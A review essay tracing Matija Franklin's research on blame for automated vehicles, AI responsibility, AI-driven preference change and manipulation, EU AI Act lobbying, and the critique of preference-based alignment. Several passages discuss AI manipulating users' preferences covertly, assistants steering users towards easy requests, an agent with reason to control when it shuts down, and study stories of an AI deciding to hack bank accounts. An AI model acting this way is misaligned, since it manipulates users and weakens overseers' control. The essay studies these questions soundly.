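# Matija Franklin: from cognitive science at University College London to Google DeepMind

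## Research on causal judgment and blame at University College London, 2019 to 2022

Matija Franklin is a behavioural scientist who studies how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect one another. He trained in psychology at the University of Cambridge and then University College London (UCL). He is now a research scientist on Google DeepMind's Humanity, Ethics and Alignment Research Team, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He began with experiments on financial choices and on how people blame machines. He then studied AI systems that change what people want, and later the safety of large groups of AI agents.

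Franklin did his doctoral research at UCL's Causal Cognition Lab. According to his OECD contributor profile, he studied the assumptions AI systems make about humans, those humans make about AI agents, and how both affect human-AI interaction. The UCL experiments concern the human assumptions, specifically what people take for granted about a machine when it does harm.

### Nudges and boosts

Before UCL, Franklin studied cooperation, decision-making, consumer psychology and nudge theory, according to a biography in the magazine Behavioral Scientist from his time as a Cambridge graduate student. In March 2019, when he gave a Cambridge talk titled *Comparing nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty*, he was also building a scheduler for people's working days that combined behavioural research with machine learning.

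The paper behind that talk, *Optimising nudges and boosts for financial decisions under uncertainty* (Franklin, Folke and Ruggeri, 2019), came out later the same year. It compared two ways of helping people choose better. A nudge steers people towards an option without taking any other option away. A boost teaches people something, and aims to improve their competence to make their own choices (Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, 2017).

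The main trial gave 1,009 Americans eight hypothetical choices between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. One choice was between a sure $200 and a 25% chance of $910. The gamble's expected value (the payoff multiplied by its probability) is $227.50, so the researchers counted it as the better choice. One group saw the expected values written out (a disclosure nudge). Another group read which option most other participants had picked (a social nudge). The boost group learned to calculate expected values and had to get three practice questions right before going on. A control group got no help.

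Boosts worked best for choices about gains, and disclosure worked best for choices about losses. Most of the benefit went to people who had chosen badly beforehand. Americans who had already chosen well did worse on gains after the boost than the control group, perhaps because the extra information distracted them. In a replication with 414 Serbians, which added two small choices for real money, the boost again helped with gains (46% of the boosted group took the better real-money gamble, against 28% of the control group), but no intervention reliably improved choices about losses. The gamble was the better option in every gain question, so the Serbian result alone cannot distinguish better judgment from a greater willingness to take risks.

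### Why cause and blame are separate questions

At UCL, Franklin turned to causal attribution, a person's judgment of how much an agent or event caused an outcome. Psychologists measure it separately from blame because the two can differ. For example, few people would blame a driver whose brakes failed without warning, even though she caused the crash.

Judgments of causation and blame do influence each other. David Lagnado, a UCL psychologist who became one of Franklin's regular co-authors, found with Shelley Channon in 2008 that people rate intentional and foreseeable actions as both more blameworthy and more causal. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, explain that this matters in court because liability requires a "but-for" cause, something without which the harm would not have happened. Most accidents have many such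 causes, so someone has to choose among them, and legal decisions about causation often rest on the same common-sense intuitions that people use outside the law. When a machine is involved, it isn't obvious in advance whether people will judge it as they would a human driver or as they would a mechanical part such as the brakes.

### Automated vehicles in difficult situations

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) asked whether people judge a machine less harshly when it is in a difficult situation, and whether they are equally lenient towards a human. Edmond Awad, of the University of Exeter Business School, had already studied blame in partly automated cars.

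The question matters because different situations are difficult for humans and machines. A machine is better suited than a human to the split-second reaction needed when a drunk person jumps in front of the car. Passing a stationary vehicle by illegally crossing the central line, when there is no other way around, is trivial for most humans but difficult for a machine that has never encountered the situation. One would therefore expect people to blame machines less in novel situations and humans less in complex ones.

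In the first study, 198 participants each read six stories about a driver's mistake that ended in a crash. The driver was either a human or a machine, and the situation was either simple or complex. Each participant saw only one of these four combinations and rated the driver's blame and causal role. Participants gave machines higher ratings than humans on both measures for the same mistakes. They gave both kinds of driver lower ratings when the situation was complex.

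The second study added novel situations to the simple and complex ones, and each of its 317 participants judged five stories. Mean blame, summed over the five stories, was 367 in simple situations, 306 in novel ones and 234 in complex ones, or about 73, 61 and 47 per story on a 100-point scale. Causal ratings followed the same order (383, 313 and 251). Participants again blamed machines more than humans overall, and also in novel and complex situations, but the comparison was inconclusive in simple ones. The paper's figure captions and main text give different F statistics for the same comparisons, so the means and the direction of the effects deserve more trust than the exact test values.

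So people made allowances for difficulty, but they did not adjust them for the kind of driver. The gap between drivers was also small compared with the gap between situations. Franklin and his co-authors argue that a small gap can still matter because press coverage and social influence would magnify it. That is plausible, but they collected no data on either.

The paper considers several explanations for why a machine would get more blame than a person for the same mistake, and ends with one that it cannot rule out.

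Participants seem to have noticed which situations were hard, since they rated complex situations as the most difficult and novel ones as more novel than simple ones. They also thought the same situation was harder for a machine than for a human, which makes the extra blame for machines more puzzling. Shared responsibility does not explain the extra blame, because a machine's developers, designers and manufacturers could absorb some of it, which should have lowered the machine's score.

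A better possible explanation is that people expect machines to be excellent drivers and judge them harshly when they fall short. But participants thought the machine was more likely than the human to make a mistake. The authors treat this as a refutation, which seems too strong because participants answered the question after reading five stories about crashes. The authors concede in their limitations that the stories could have shaped the answers.

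The remaining explanation is that people hold machines to a higher standard regardless of what they expect of them. Participants who trusted automated vehicles more also blamed them more, which is consistent with this explanation, but trust accounted for less than 3% of the variation in blame. The researchers also considered whether machines get more blame because people see them as more causal. The ratings are consistent with that too, but as the researchers point out, it leaves unexplained why people would see the machine as more causal.

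They also note that a larger sample would have given more conclusive results, and that their participants, recruited through the online marketplace MTurk and including people from the UK, were not fully representative.

### When a human and a machine share the car

Awad's earlier work seems at first to conflict with these findings. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a 2018 preprint whose final version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, Awad, Levine and colleagues gave participants stories in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one driver had made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less. Awad and his co-authors concluded that juries could go too easy on faulty AI components, so federal law may have to set the standards instead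 of tort cases.

The two results come from different comparisons. In the shared-control cases, participants divide responsibility between two drivers of the same car, and a negligent human seems to reduce the blame placed on the machine. The 2021 stories have only one driver, and the study compares people who read about a machine with people who read about a human. It is quite possible that a fully automated car draws more blame than a human driver would for the same error, while a partly automated car draws less than it should.

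### The 2022 framework

Results that depend this much on the set-up call for some account of what drives them. In 2022 Franklin, Hal Ashton, Awad and Lagnado offered one in *Causal framework of artificial autonomous agent responsibility*, a paper for a conference on AI, ethics and society. Ashton also wrote with Franklin about preference change. The framework breaks a judgment of responsibility into factors. Carro and Lagnado, who reused it four years later to classify what participants wrote, define them as follows:

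- Role: the agent's part in the interaction, for example as a partner or as someone carrying out a delegated task.
- Knowledge: how far the agent itself can foresee the outcomes of its actions.
- Objective foreseeability: how likely the outcome really is, whatever the agent expects.
- Capability: the agent's competencies and skills.
- Intent and desire: what the agent is committed to doing, and what it wants.
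- Autonomy: whether the agent can make its own decision without another agent's control.
- Character: how responsible or irresponsible the agent is in the moral sense, as distinct from its capacity to bear responsibility.

Some of these definitions link one factor to another. Desires contribute to the reasoning that leads to an intention, but a person can want something without committing to do it. An agent's role determines which skills it needs, so lacking a particular skill can count against one agent but not another.

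The framework also shows why the 2021 result was so hard to explain. A machine driver differs from a human driver on nearly every factor in the framework, so a study that changes only who is driving can show that the difference matters, but not which factor is responsible. Identifying the responsible factor requires varying the factors one at a time.

### Later experiments on autonomy

Carro and Lagnado varied autonomy in stories where an AI system, or in some versions a person, hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank. The stories differ in who sets the goal and who decides on the hacking. About 160 people took part in the main experiment and another 160 in a version that swapped the roles. Lagnado is an author of both the framework and the test, so the test continues the same line of research and is not an outside check on it. The table gives mean ratings out of 100.

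| Story | Cause: human | Cause: AI | Blame: human | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI sets the goal and decides to hack | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

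When the AI followed an order, participants held the human more responsible, even though the AI did the hacking and was closer to the outcome. When the AI chose the method, they held the AI more responsible. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Responsibility seems to have shifted when the AI made the decision to hack, rather than gradually as its autonomy increased.

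The first story describes the user as malicious, and he asks for a crime, while in the second he makes a vague and innocent request. The AI's autonomy increases as the user's guilt decreases, so intent and who broke a rule could explain much of the flip. The participants' own explanations also suggest this. In a preliminary study of 50 people using the second story, 26% of responses referred to intent or foreseeability, 20% to autonomy, 18% to the violation of a norm and 6% to capability.

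In both swapped stories, participants rated the human as more causal. A human who ordered the hack scored 82 for causality, while an AI that gave the same order scored 56. A human who decided to hack scored 93, and an AI that did so scored 80. Carro and Lagnado connect this to the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, in which people assign blame according to how much personal control an actor had. That control depends on whether the actor chose freely, how directly the act produced the harm, and whether the actor wanted and foresaw the result. A human can refuse an instruction, while an AI that complies may look as if it had no choice. This reading is reasonable, but the researchers did not measure perceived control.

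Another of their experiments added a developer who had skipped safety tests before release. This bears on the 2021 paper, in which Franklin and his co-authors reasoned that the people behind a machine should dilute its blame, but set that possibility aside because the machine got more blame anyway. In the story where the AI decides to hack, participants gave the developer a causal rating of 82. Adding the developer lowered the user's rating from 51 to 38 but did not significantly change the AI's.

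In the swapped stories, people blamed the human more than the machine for the same decision, which contradicts the 2021 finding. Other evidence is also divided. According to Carro and Lagnado, a 2025 driving study co-authored by Awad again found more blame for the system, a healthcare study found little difference, and an agriculture study found less blame for a robot than for a person. The extra blame for machines may be specific to driving, but it is uncertain even there. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants on automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed agents that broke a norm more than agents that kept to it, and it made no difference whether the agent was a human or a machine.

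## How AI systems change what people want: papers and policy work, 2022 to 2024

Franklin's doctoral research also covered the assumptions about people built into AI systems. A common assumption is that people's preferences stay the same while a system learns them. For example, a music service records what a listener plays, infers what she likes and recommends more of it. But people often come to like what they do, so if the service changes what she plays, it may also change what she likes.

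*The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that when recommendations fit users better over time, it is hard to tell why. The system may have learned what users like, the users may have changed, or the system may have led them to behave in ways that raise its score.

They point to two processes that reinforce each other. Recommenders suggest popular items more often, which makes those items more popular still, and people tend to like things more when they see them often. Users' tastes narrow and become easier to predict, which benefits the system's owner even if nobody intended it. People may also adopt preferences that someone else attributes to them. In a 2012 experiment, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered participants' recorded preferences, and participants often changed their views to match.

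Hal Ashton studies algorithmic misconduct, according to his OECD.AI profile. His work on whether a program can intend a result became useful when the group began writing about law. Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, co-wrote Franklin's main paper on preference change and most of his work on EU legislation. Stuart Armstrong, of the University of Oxford, had already shown why behaviour alone cannot reveal what a person wants.

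### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward function (a numerical description of what a person wants) from that person's behaviour. They modelled behaviour as p(R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns it into actions. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The program has to infer both R and p from the behaviour alone.

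Suppose a woman always chooses coffee over tea. Three explanations fit equally well:

- She likes coffee and chooses what she likes most.
- She dislikes coffee and chooses what she likes least.
- She has no preference, and would choose coffee whatever she liked.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that, with a suitable planner, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. This matters for an AI trying to serve her because, whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

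Choosing the simplest explanation can make this problem worse. The three explanations above need little more than a description of the behaviour itself, so they are simpler than a realistic account of a person's biases. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in the realistic account also gives an explanation that is about as simple, but in which the person wants the opposite. This part of the argument is only partly formal, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it.

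Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which it cannot get from observation. For example, it might assume that a person who regrets a purchase made a mistake. People seem to share many assumptions like this, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

All of this applies even when preferences stay fixed. Inferring a person's preferences is harder still if the system's recommendations keep changing them.

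### The proposal for a science of preferences

In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues proposed a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change preferences. Economists often infer preferences from choices, while philosophers often ask people directly. Franklin and colleagues defined a preference much more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking for something. Habits, emotions and goals can all be preferences under this definition.

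The authors think any ethics of preference change must consider two more kinds of preference. A meta-preference is about one's own preferences, as when someone has a racist instinct and wishes she did not. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. Someone might be happy to acquire a taste through practice, but not through hidden messages.

Their causal diagram connects preference, behaviour, capability (a person's physical and psychological skills) and choice architecture (the physical and social environment in which she chooses). Behaviour and each of the other three influence each other. Choice architecture also directly affects capability and preference. Capability affects preference because people tend to prefer things they find easy.

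Suppose a music service gives a jazz fan a playlist that is mostly pop. The playlist is part of the choice architecture, and what she plays is her behaviour. She plays more pop because it is there, and starts to like it more. She may also get better at following it, which makes it more enjoyable. What she plays then shapes the next playlist.

The table shows two versions of this loop, using invented numbers and leaving out capability. At first, the listener would choose pop 40% of the time if left alone, but 80% of the playlist is pop. Each week, the share of pop she plays is halfway between her preference and the playlist's share. In the first version, her preference then moves halfway towards what she played and the playlist stays the same, while in the second, the playlist moves halfway and her preference stays the same.

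| Week | Listener changes: preference | Playlist | Plays | Recommender learns: preference | Playlist | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 80 | 68.8 | 40 | 62.5 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 63.1 | 80 | 71.6 | 40 | 56.9 | 48.4 |

In both versions, the gap between playlist and preference falls from 40 points to about 17. Engineers who measured only how well the playlist suited the listener could not tell whether the system had learned her taste or changed it. In this simple example they could tell from her plays, which rise in one version and fall in the other. In practice both processes can happen at once, and the engineers never see the preference directly.

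Franklin and his co-authors accept some changes in preferences, since learning changes them too. A permissible change has to satisfy the person's meta-preferences and come about in a way she accepts. If the listener asks for help in learning to enjoy pop, the change seems permissible. If the service gives her the same taste through messages she can't perceive, the method is manipulative even if she likes the result.

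Franklin and his co-authors draw on guidance from behavioural science to decide which methods are acceptable. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers a technique manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler distinguishes nudges that help people from "sludge", which serves the designer's interests instead of theirs. Sludge often relies on friction, such as making a subscription needlessly hard to cancel. In a sludge audit, an organisation looks for such mechanisms and removes the ones people would not accept.

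The paper reports no new experiment. Earlier studies support individual links in the diagram, but the authors did not test the diagram as a whole or estimate how strong each link is. Their definition is also so broad that almost any product counts as changing someone's preferences. A lot therefore depends on the line between permissible change and manipulation.

That distinction is hard to maintain because meta-preferences can themselves be manipulated. A service could first persuade the listener that she ought to be someone who keeps up with the charts, and she would then endorse the change in her taste. One could ask whether she accepts how she acquired that meta-preference, but a system could also influence her views about which methods are acceptable.

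Franklin and colleagues say in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, but they give no rule for weighing one against the other.

### Experiments on AI and preference change

Later experiments supply some of the missing evidence, mostly about chatbots. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their preference.

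The analysis covered 944 people across two experiments. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. The effect appeared whether people had originally wanted a human or an AI.

These participants answered immediately after a single conversation, so the effect might not have lasted. The team also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (participants could choose both).

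The researchers also randomly assigned conversation topics. The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal topics and by 9.5 points among those who could discuss anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed non-personal topics. This suggests that personal conversations, rather than daily chatbot use alone, caused the shift. But every group used ChatGPT, so the trial had no comparison group of non-users. It also recorded what participants said they would do, not whom they actually turned to.

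This is preference change in Franklin's sense, but not necessarily manipulation. In the short experiments, people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, so some may have corrected a mistaken belief. To classify the change under the 2022 scheme, researchers would also have to ask whether participants welcomed it and accepted how it came about.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) presents a problem for the broad definition of preference. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, personal and inclined to build a bond. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, to talk with every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

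In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychosocial health.

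They interpret this as a separation between liking something and wanting more of it. Franklin's definition includes desires and habits as well as liking. A researcher who used one score for all of these could miss that some were falling while others were rising.

It is still hard to tell whether a recommender has learned what users like or changed what they like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a campaign changed how much celebrity content the system recommended. The relative increases were largest, at 1.13% and 1.71%, for users who had received a moderate amount before the campaign, compared with 0.62% for users who had received little. The researchers think the system learning from users' responses explains this uneven pattern better than a simple reminder to users does. They also found changes across 38 content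 categories, whereas habit formation would have predicted more of the same viewing. Greater engagement after the campaign therefore doesn't show that users' tastes had changed.

### Requests for the EU AI Act

Franklin and his collaborators also wanted the law to address preference change. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act. Article 5 of the draft would have banned subliminal techniques that distorted a person's behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. It would also have banned exploiting people's age or disability for the same purpose.

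In *Missing Mechanisms of Manipulation in the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argued for a broader view of manipulative techniques, vulnerable people and harm. The same four authors turned this into five requests in a March 2023 post for OECD.AI, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*. They cited a meta-analysis that found only a small and statistically insignificant effect of subliminal stimuli. A ban limited to those stimuli would miss more effective techniques. They also argued that small influences can add up, because a change in behaviour in one setting can spread to others and alter preferences.

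In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) asked legislators to add preferences to a text that mentioned only behaviour. They worried mainly that a system could change what people wanted long before it changed what they did, and so escape a rule about behaviour.

They also took a definition of manipulation from *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which Ashton co-wrote. An AI system is manipulative if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. They judged intention with a test Ashton had developed, under which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it and benefits from that outcome.

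This test would distinguish a recommender that plans for long-term listening from one that predicts only the next click. The first might predict that a change in taste will keep the listener subscribed, and choose songs to cause that change. The second could change her taste just as much, but the change would play no part in its choice of songs. Covertness is a less reliable sign of manipulation, as the paper acknowledges, because people can know they are being manipulated, for example by a guilt trip.

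A September 2023 post by the same three authors, *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, repeated most of these requests but narrowed the proposed ban on distorting preferences to cases likely to cause significant harm. In *The therapeutic caveat*, published in January 2024, Franklin, Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Philip Moreira Tomei discussed an exemption for therapy. They feared that companies would describe manipulative products as therapeutic, and wanted companies to explain and justify any persuasion their products used.

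The table compares the requests with the Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

| Request | Adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Cover techniques that are not subliminal | Article 5 also covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| Require informed consent for experiments that materially alter behaviour | Not in Article 5 |
| Use sludge audits | Not in Article 5 |
| Treat exploitable psychological differences as vulnerabilities | Article 5 lists only age, disability and social or economic situation |
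| Count lost time and autonomy as harms | Article 5 requires "significant harm" and names neither |
| Ban the distortion of preferences | Article 5 refers to behaviour |
| Define the therapeutic exemption | Article 5 has no such exemption, but a recital protects lawful medical treatment |

The request on techniques was the most successful, but it is uncertain how much Franklin's group contributed. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to its version in June 2023. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024), in *Regulating AI*, write that Parliament acted partly in response to critics, including Franklin and his co-authors, but don't show how the criticism influenced the vote.

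Others had made similar requests. In January 2022, the Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* recommended removing the reference to subliminal techniques and adding a mention of harm to society. Parliament's version also mentioned "personality traits" as a vulnerability, which was close to another of the group's requests, but the adopted Article 5 does not include the phrase.

A recital (a passage explaining the purpose of the rules) in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* comes closer to the group's concerns. It describes manipulative techniques as ones that impair autonomy, decision-making or free choice. But the harms it singles out are to physical health, psychological health and financial interests, so loss of autonomy is part of the method rather than a named harm. It also mentions harms that build up over time, which partly addresses the worry about delay.

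The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 (Spinhoven, 2025, *A closer look at the EU AI Act*), and the Commission published guidelines on them the same month. According to *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, a legal commentary, the guidelines do not treat advertising based on a user's preferences as inherently prohibited. The commentary suggests that a system that hides cancellation buttons or creates false urgency comes much closer to breaking the law. Both practices are typical examples of sludge, but the Act does not require sludge audits.

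The guidelines also address the danger that the January 2024 post described. *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes the guidelines' example of a chatbot that offers mental health support to people with mental disabilities and exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. Article 5 prohibits such a system even though its provider calls it therapeutic.

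A chatbot that gradually led people to prefer its company to other people's would be a harder case. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot used a prohibited technique or exploited a listed vulnerability, that this materially distorted people's behaviour, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. The change in preference would not be enough on its own.

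## The case against preferences as the target of AI alignment, 2023 to 2026

The law can forbid some ways of changing what people want, but the designers of an AI assistant still have to decide what it should aim for. AI alignment is the project of making AI systems reliably act in accordance with human values, and much of the research takes people's preferences as the target. Preferences are a less reliable target if the system can change them.

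Franklin worked on this problem with Ashton, Tan Zhi-Xuan of MIT and Micah Carroll of UC Berkeley, whose definition of manipulation Franklin had already used. They presented an early version of their argument in 2023 at the closing retreat of the Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) summer fellowship. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published the final version in *Philosophical Studies* in November 2024. Franklin is the third of four authors, so the arguments should not be credited to Franklin alone.

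In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call the usual approach "preferentist" and divide it into four theses. They say most work on alignment assumes at least two of these.

| Thesis | Main objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices roughly maximise a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) | People make systematic errors, and some values do not fit on one scale | Model people's limited reasoning and the reasons behind their preferences |
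| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and AI should meet that standard | Rationality does not require a complete ranking of outcomes | Build tools with a limited scope, and systems that can reason about norms |
| AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences | Preferences change over time and between contexts | Follow norms suited to the system's role |
| AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences | Combining preferences can hide serious harm | Follow norms that the people affected agree on |

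### The noisy-choice model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, relies on the first thesis. People compare pairs of answers, a program works out a reward score that would explain their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. People sometimes pick the answer they like less, so the program needs a model of error. The most common one is:

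P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the option with higher expected utility. If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better one is e^β / (e^β + 1). This probability is 0.50 when β is 0, about 0.73 when β is 1 and about 0.99 when β is 5.

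RLHF runs this calculation backwards. If people choose answer A over answer B 73% of the time and β is 1, the program infers that A is worth one unit more than B.

The model treats errors as random, so it predicts that people will choose the better option more than half the time whenever β is above zero. But real errors often go in one direction. Suppose a shopper wants the cheaper of two deals but picks the more expensive one 80% of the time because its label says "half price". With β at 1, the program infers that the more expensive deal is worth about 1.39 units more to her. Observing more of these choices would only increase its confidence in that wrong conclusion.

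Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would treat the shopper as "resource-rational", meaning she makes sensible use of limited time and attention. She trusts the label because comparing prices takes effort. A program with this model could give more weight to choices she made after careful thought. They suggest the program might also avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which behaviour fits any set of preferences. If so, it is because the model assumes people are trying to get what they want.

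Some options are hard to compare on a single scale. The paper gives the example of someone who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equal, adding $100 to one option would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. A single utility number cannot represent this distinction, and the noisy-choice model would treat a 50–50 split as a tie. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

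Utilities also leave out people's reasons. Two people might choose the same film, one because it is beautifully shot and the other because it is short, and their next choices could be quite different. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, but did not test, a model of decisions with three stages. A person evaluates the options separately on each value, combines those judgments where she can, and then decides. Someone thinking about emigrating could judge her options separately on freedom and security and find no way to combine the two judgments.

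### Whether rational agents must maximise utility

Many alignment researchers expected advanced AI to maximise expected utility because an agent that did otherwise could be exploited. Suppose an agent has A and cannot rank B against either A or A-minus, a slightly worse version of A. It might trade A for B and then B for A-minus, and end up worse off.

An agent can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. Drawing on work by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a rational agent can leave some options unranked.

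They think this could make AI safer. An assistant that maximises its total reward across all conversations has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. The authors suggest giving the assistant a complete ranking of outcomes within any fixed sequence of requests, but no ranking between sequences. It would then have no reason to prefer easy requests to hard ones. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

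When the preprint came out, a critic raised a further problem, using the example of an agent that shuts down at random half the time. When it keeps running, it succeeds in 90% of cases and fails in 10%, so overall it succeeds 45% of the time and fails 5% of the time. If it can predict failures, it can always shut down in those cases and shut down less often in the others. It then still shuts down half the time, but succeeds the other half. So an agent with no preference between running and shutting down could still have a reason to control when it shuts down.

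### Why preferences are an unstable target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a place for reward learning. People buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to trade cost against quality, so a single score can work well for those tasks. A single score is harder to use for a general assistant that helps someone across many parts of life for a long time.

One reason not to use preferences as the target of alignment is that they depend on context. People who rate chatbot answers usually respond to narrow questions, such as how well an answer follows the instructions, so their ratings are weak evidence of what would be good for a user overall.

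Preferences also change. If someone changes her mind because she learns a fact, the assistant can aim for what she would want if she were well informed. But people also take up new ways of life, or learn to want less because little is available to them. In these cases the new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones. The assistant could then do one of three things:

- Satisfy her current preferences, which risks shifting them in undesirable ways.
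- Combine her past, present and future preferences, which requires deciding how much each should count.
- Allow only legitimate changes, which requires a standard of legitimacy.

Other people shape preferences too. A parent's wishes depend on a child's welfare, and a person in an oppressive community may want what the community expects. A system could model these influences accurately and still have no basis for choosing which of them to respect.

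In all these cases there are several sets of preferences, and which set should count can't be decided from the preferences alone. This is a good argument that preferences are not enough, but they are still relevant. The authors still want AI systems to use them as evidence of what people value.

### The norms of a good assistant

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes aligning each system with norms suited to its role instead of preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should act as a good assistant would, which means admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to her, letting her values develop without manipulating them, and respecting other people.

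Suppose a user is furious with a colleague and asks her AI assistant to email the whole office about his private medical history. A system that satisfied her present preference would send the email. A system that aimed for her informed preferences might ask her to wait until morning, in case she would regret it. Even if she still wanted to send it the next day, a good assistant would refuse because the email would harm her colleague. The assistant could instead help her write a fair complaint to her manager.

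A preferentist could reply that the colleague's preferences count too. Counting them would often give the right answer, but his privacy would then depend on how strongly she feels, because her preference could outweigh his if she were angry enough.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already partly aligns models with norms. Companies ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so the ratings are evidence about a norm, not just about what the raters want. If that is right, acting on the critique would change training less than its title suggests. The larger change would be in who decides what "helpful" and "harmless" mean.

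### Agreement or aggregation

The usual argument for combining everyone's preferences comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI obey the rules of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

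If people leave some options unranked, they do not have utility functions of this kind, so the theorem does not apply. Even when the theorem applies, it does not determine how much weight each person should get.

RLHF also combines the preferences of many people by pooling their ratings. According to research that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule based on how each voter ranks the options. With only two answers, it is a majority vote, so sixty raters who slightly prefer an insulting joke would outvote forty whom it demeans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the people most at risk of harm more weight or, in some cases, a veto.

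They want the people affected by a system to negotiate its norms. This is a form of contractualism, the view that moral principles get their authority from agreement. They expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for comparing everyone's preferences. They also doubt that any company or government would have an incentive to build an AI that served all of humanity impartially.

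When people can't agree, the authors suggest using norms that people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, or letting each group run its own system if that system has little effect on others. Neither suggestion helps much when a system could seriously harm outsiders and its owners benefit from refusing to negotiate. In those cases, the authors mostly hope that people will agree on minimum safety standards.

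### How a preferentist could reply

One reply is that alignment needs better models of preferences, not a different target. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) takes a similar approach, though not in response to Zhi-Xuan's group. It proposes AI agents that infer another agent's model of the world, including its preferences, and then act to fulfil them. A richer model could explain why two people chose the same film. But even a perfect record of what someone wanted at 20, 40 and 60 would not determine which of those preferences an assistant should serve.

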